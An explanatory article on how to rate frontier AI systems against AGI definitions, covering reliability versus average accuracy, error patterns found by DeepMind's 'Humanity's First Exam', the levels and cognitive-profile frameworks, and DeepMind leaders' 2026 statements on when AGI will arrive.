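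An ordinary average doesn't show this kind of unreliability. Suppose one model always gets the same 97 questions out of 100 right and the other three wrong, while a second has a 97% chance on every question. Both average 97%. But if testers ask each question four times, the first model is right all four times on 97% of the questions and the second on only about 89% (0.97⁴). Users can learn which questions to avoid with the first model but not with the second, whose risk of failure grows with the length of a job. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that a model like the second can still fail most jobs with many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, it would fail more than half of all jobs with 23 or more steps.

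In the cognitive framework, variation between a system's answers is a source of uncertainty in its score, which testers should reduce by asking more questions. *Humanity's First Exam* treats the same variation as a property of the system worth measuring. A hospital would want to know both the system's average score and how much its answers vary, but a profile based on average scores would leave out the variation.

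Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path made up 31%, and miscounting objects 23%. Many visual errors were to be expected, because 58% of the questions include images. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text, which is stronger evidence of a real weakness.

These error rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Two of the models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. All five came from the first half of 2026, and they included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's later models may have had a slight advantage, because fewer of the questions were ones their predecessors had failed. The researchers tested models without outside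 tools to measure the model alone, so a product that can enlarge part of an image before answering might do better.

Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of the questions private. Google is asking the public for new questions that current models get wrong, and is offering $50,000 in Kaggle merchandise as prizes. The deadline is 15 December.

### A level for a frontier system

An AI system might prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet sometimes miscount the mugs in a photograph. Such a system would arguably be Superhuman at proving theorems. But Morris and colleagues base a general system's level on its performance at most cognitive tasks, so these two tasks alone don't determine its level.

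The strongest case is for rating the AI of 2026 as Competent AGI, which means matching the median skilled adult on most tasks. Weak mathematics helped keep the chatbots of 2023 at the Emerging level, but AI is no longer weak at mathematics. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that learning an unfamiliar task is no longer an obvious weakness either, at least within a single session.

A skeptic could still argue for Emerging by defining "most" strictly. Suppose a benchmark gives an equal number of tasks to each of the six areas that the 2023 paper suggests, and the system reaches the Competent level on everything except spatial reasoning, where it fails every task. It passes five-sixths of the benchmark, or 83%, which makes it a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half but only an Emerging AGI if it means 90%. The example is too harsh on spatial reasoning, since current models get most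 visual questions right, but it also assumes success in understanding people and in creativity, for which the scores above offer no evidence.

Expert AGI would be much harder to establish. The system would have to match the 90th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, including ordinary professional work. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of completing tasks by typing commands. Neither score can support or rule out an Expert rating until experienced office workers and programmers have attempted the same tasks.

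### A profile for the same system

The cognitive framework avoids the argument over "most", but it requires more data. Several faculties now have at least one relevant result, though none of these results is sufficient.

| Faculty | Relevant 2026 result | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Leading models make occasional mistakes on easy visual questions | Harder visual questions, speech and video, with scores from a cross-section of adults |
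| Generation | Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | A test that separates operating a computer from planning what to do with it |
| Learning | Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3 | Evidence that a system retains what it learns |
| Memory | Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, with tools | A result without tools, and tests of remembering events and intentions |
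| Executive functions | Turn Bench exposed failures to change plans | A large human baseline and harder games |
| Problem solving | Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Problems outside mathematics, with human scores |

Problem solving would probably be the highest point of the profile. In mathematics, the percentile would be close to 100 simply because hardly anyone in a cross-section of adults could solve a research-level problem.

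Where current AI would rank against people on perception is harder to guess, because it depends on how difficult the tasks are. On an easy test, a small difference in accuracy can greatly change a system's percentile. Suppose 1,000 adults answer 50 easy visual questions, and 700 get full marks, 200 miss one question and 100 miss more. A system that misses one question is 98% correct but outscores only 100 people, which puts it at the 10th percentile.

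Now suppose the testers add 50 hard visual questions, such as tracking several moving objects at once, and the system gets 35 of them right. Its total is 84 out of 100. If the median adult's total is 75, the system is above the median on perception, although it still makes the same mistake on the easy questions. This second result is closer to what Burnell and colleagues recommend, because the questions cover a range of difficulty. It gives a fairer estimate of overall visual ability, but it could hide the mistakes that *Humanity's First Exam* was designed to find.

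The faculties most likely to lower a model's profile are also the ones with the least evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 could not store long-term memories, and quick learning within a game doesn't show that newer models can. For attention, metacognition and social cognition, placing a 2026 model above or below the human median would be a guess.

### What DeepMind's leaders say about AGI

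Shane Legg, a co-author of both DeepMind papers, told the Financial Times in September 2026 that it was premature to declare that AGI had been achieved. He was speaking around the launch of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI that he co-directs.

The three directors think AGI is close. Their introduction on the DeepMind Institute website begins "As we near AGI". In their launch essay, they acknowledge that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but write that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The institute publishes its essays as their authors' views, not Google's.

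According to Constantin, the essay requires an AGI to have every cognitive ability of the human brain. That definition specifies no level or percentile. It is closer to the cognitive framework, in which a strong faculty can't make up for a weak one, than to the levels scheme, which requires a system to do only most tasks. It also explains how Legg could reject Huang's claim while expecting AGI soon, because a few basic failures are enough to rule a system out.

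Three months earlier, in June, DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg also co-wrote, had defined AGI as roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. A system that proved great theorems but miscounted mugs could meet that definition and still fall short of the September one.
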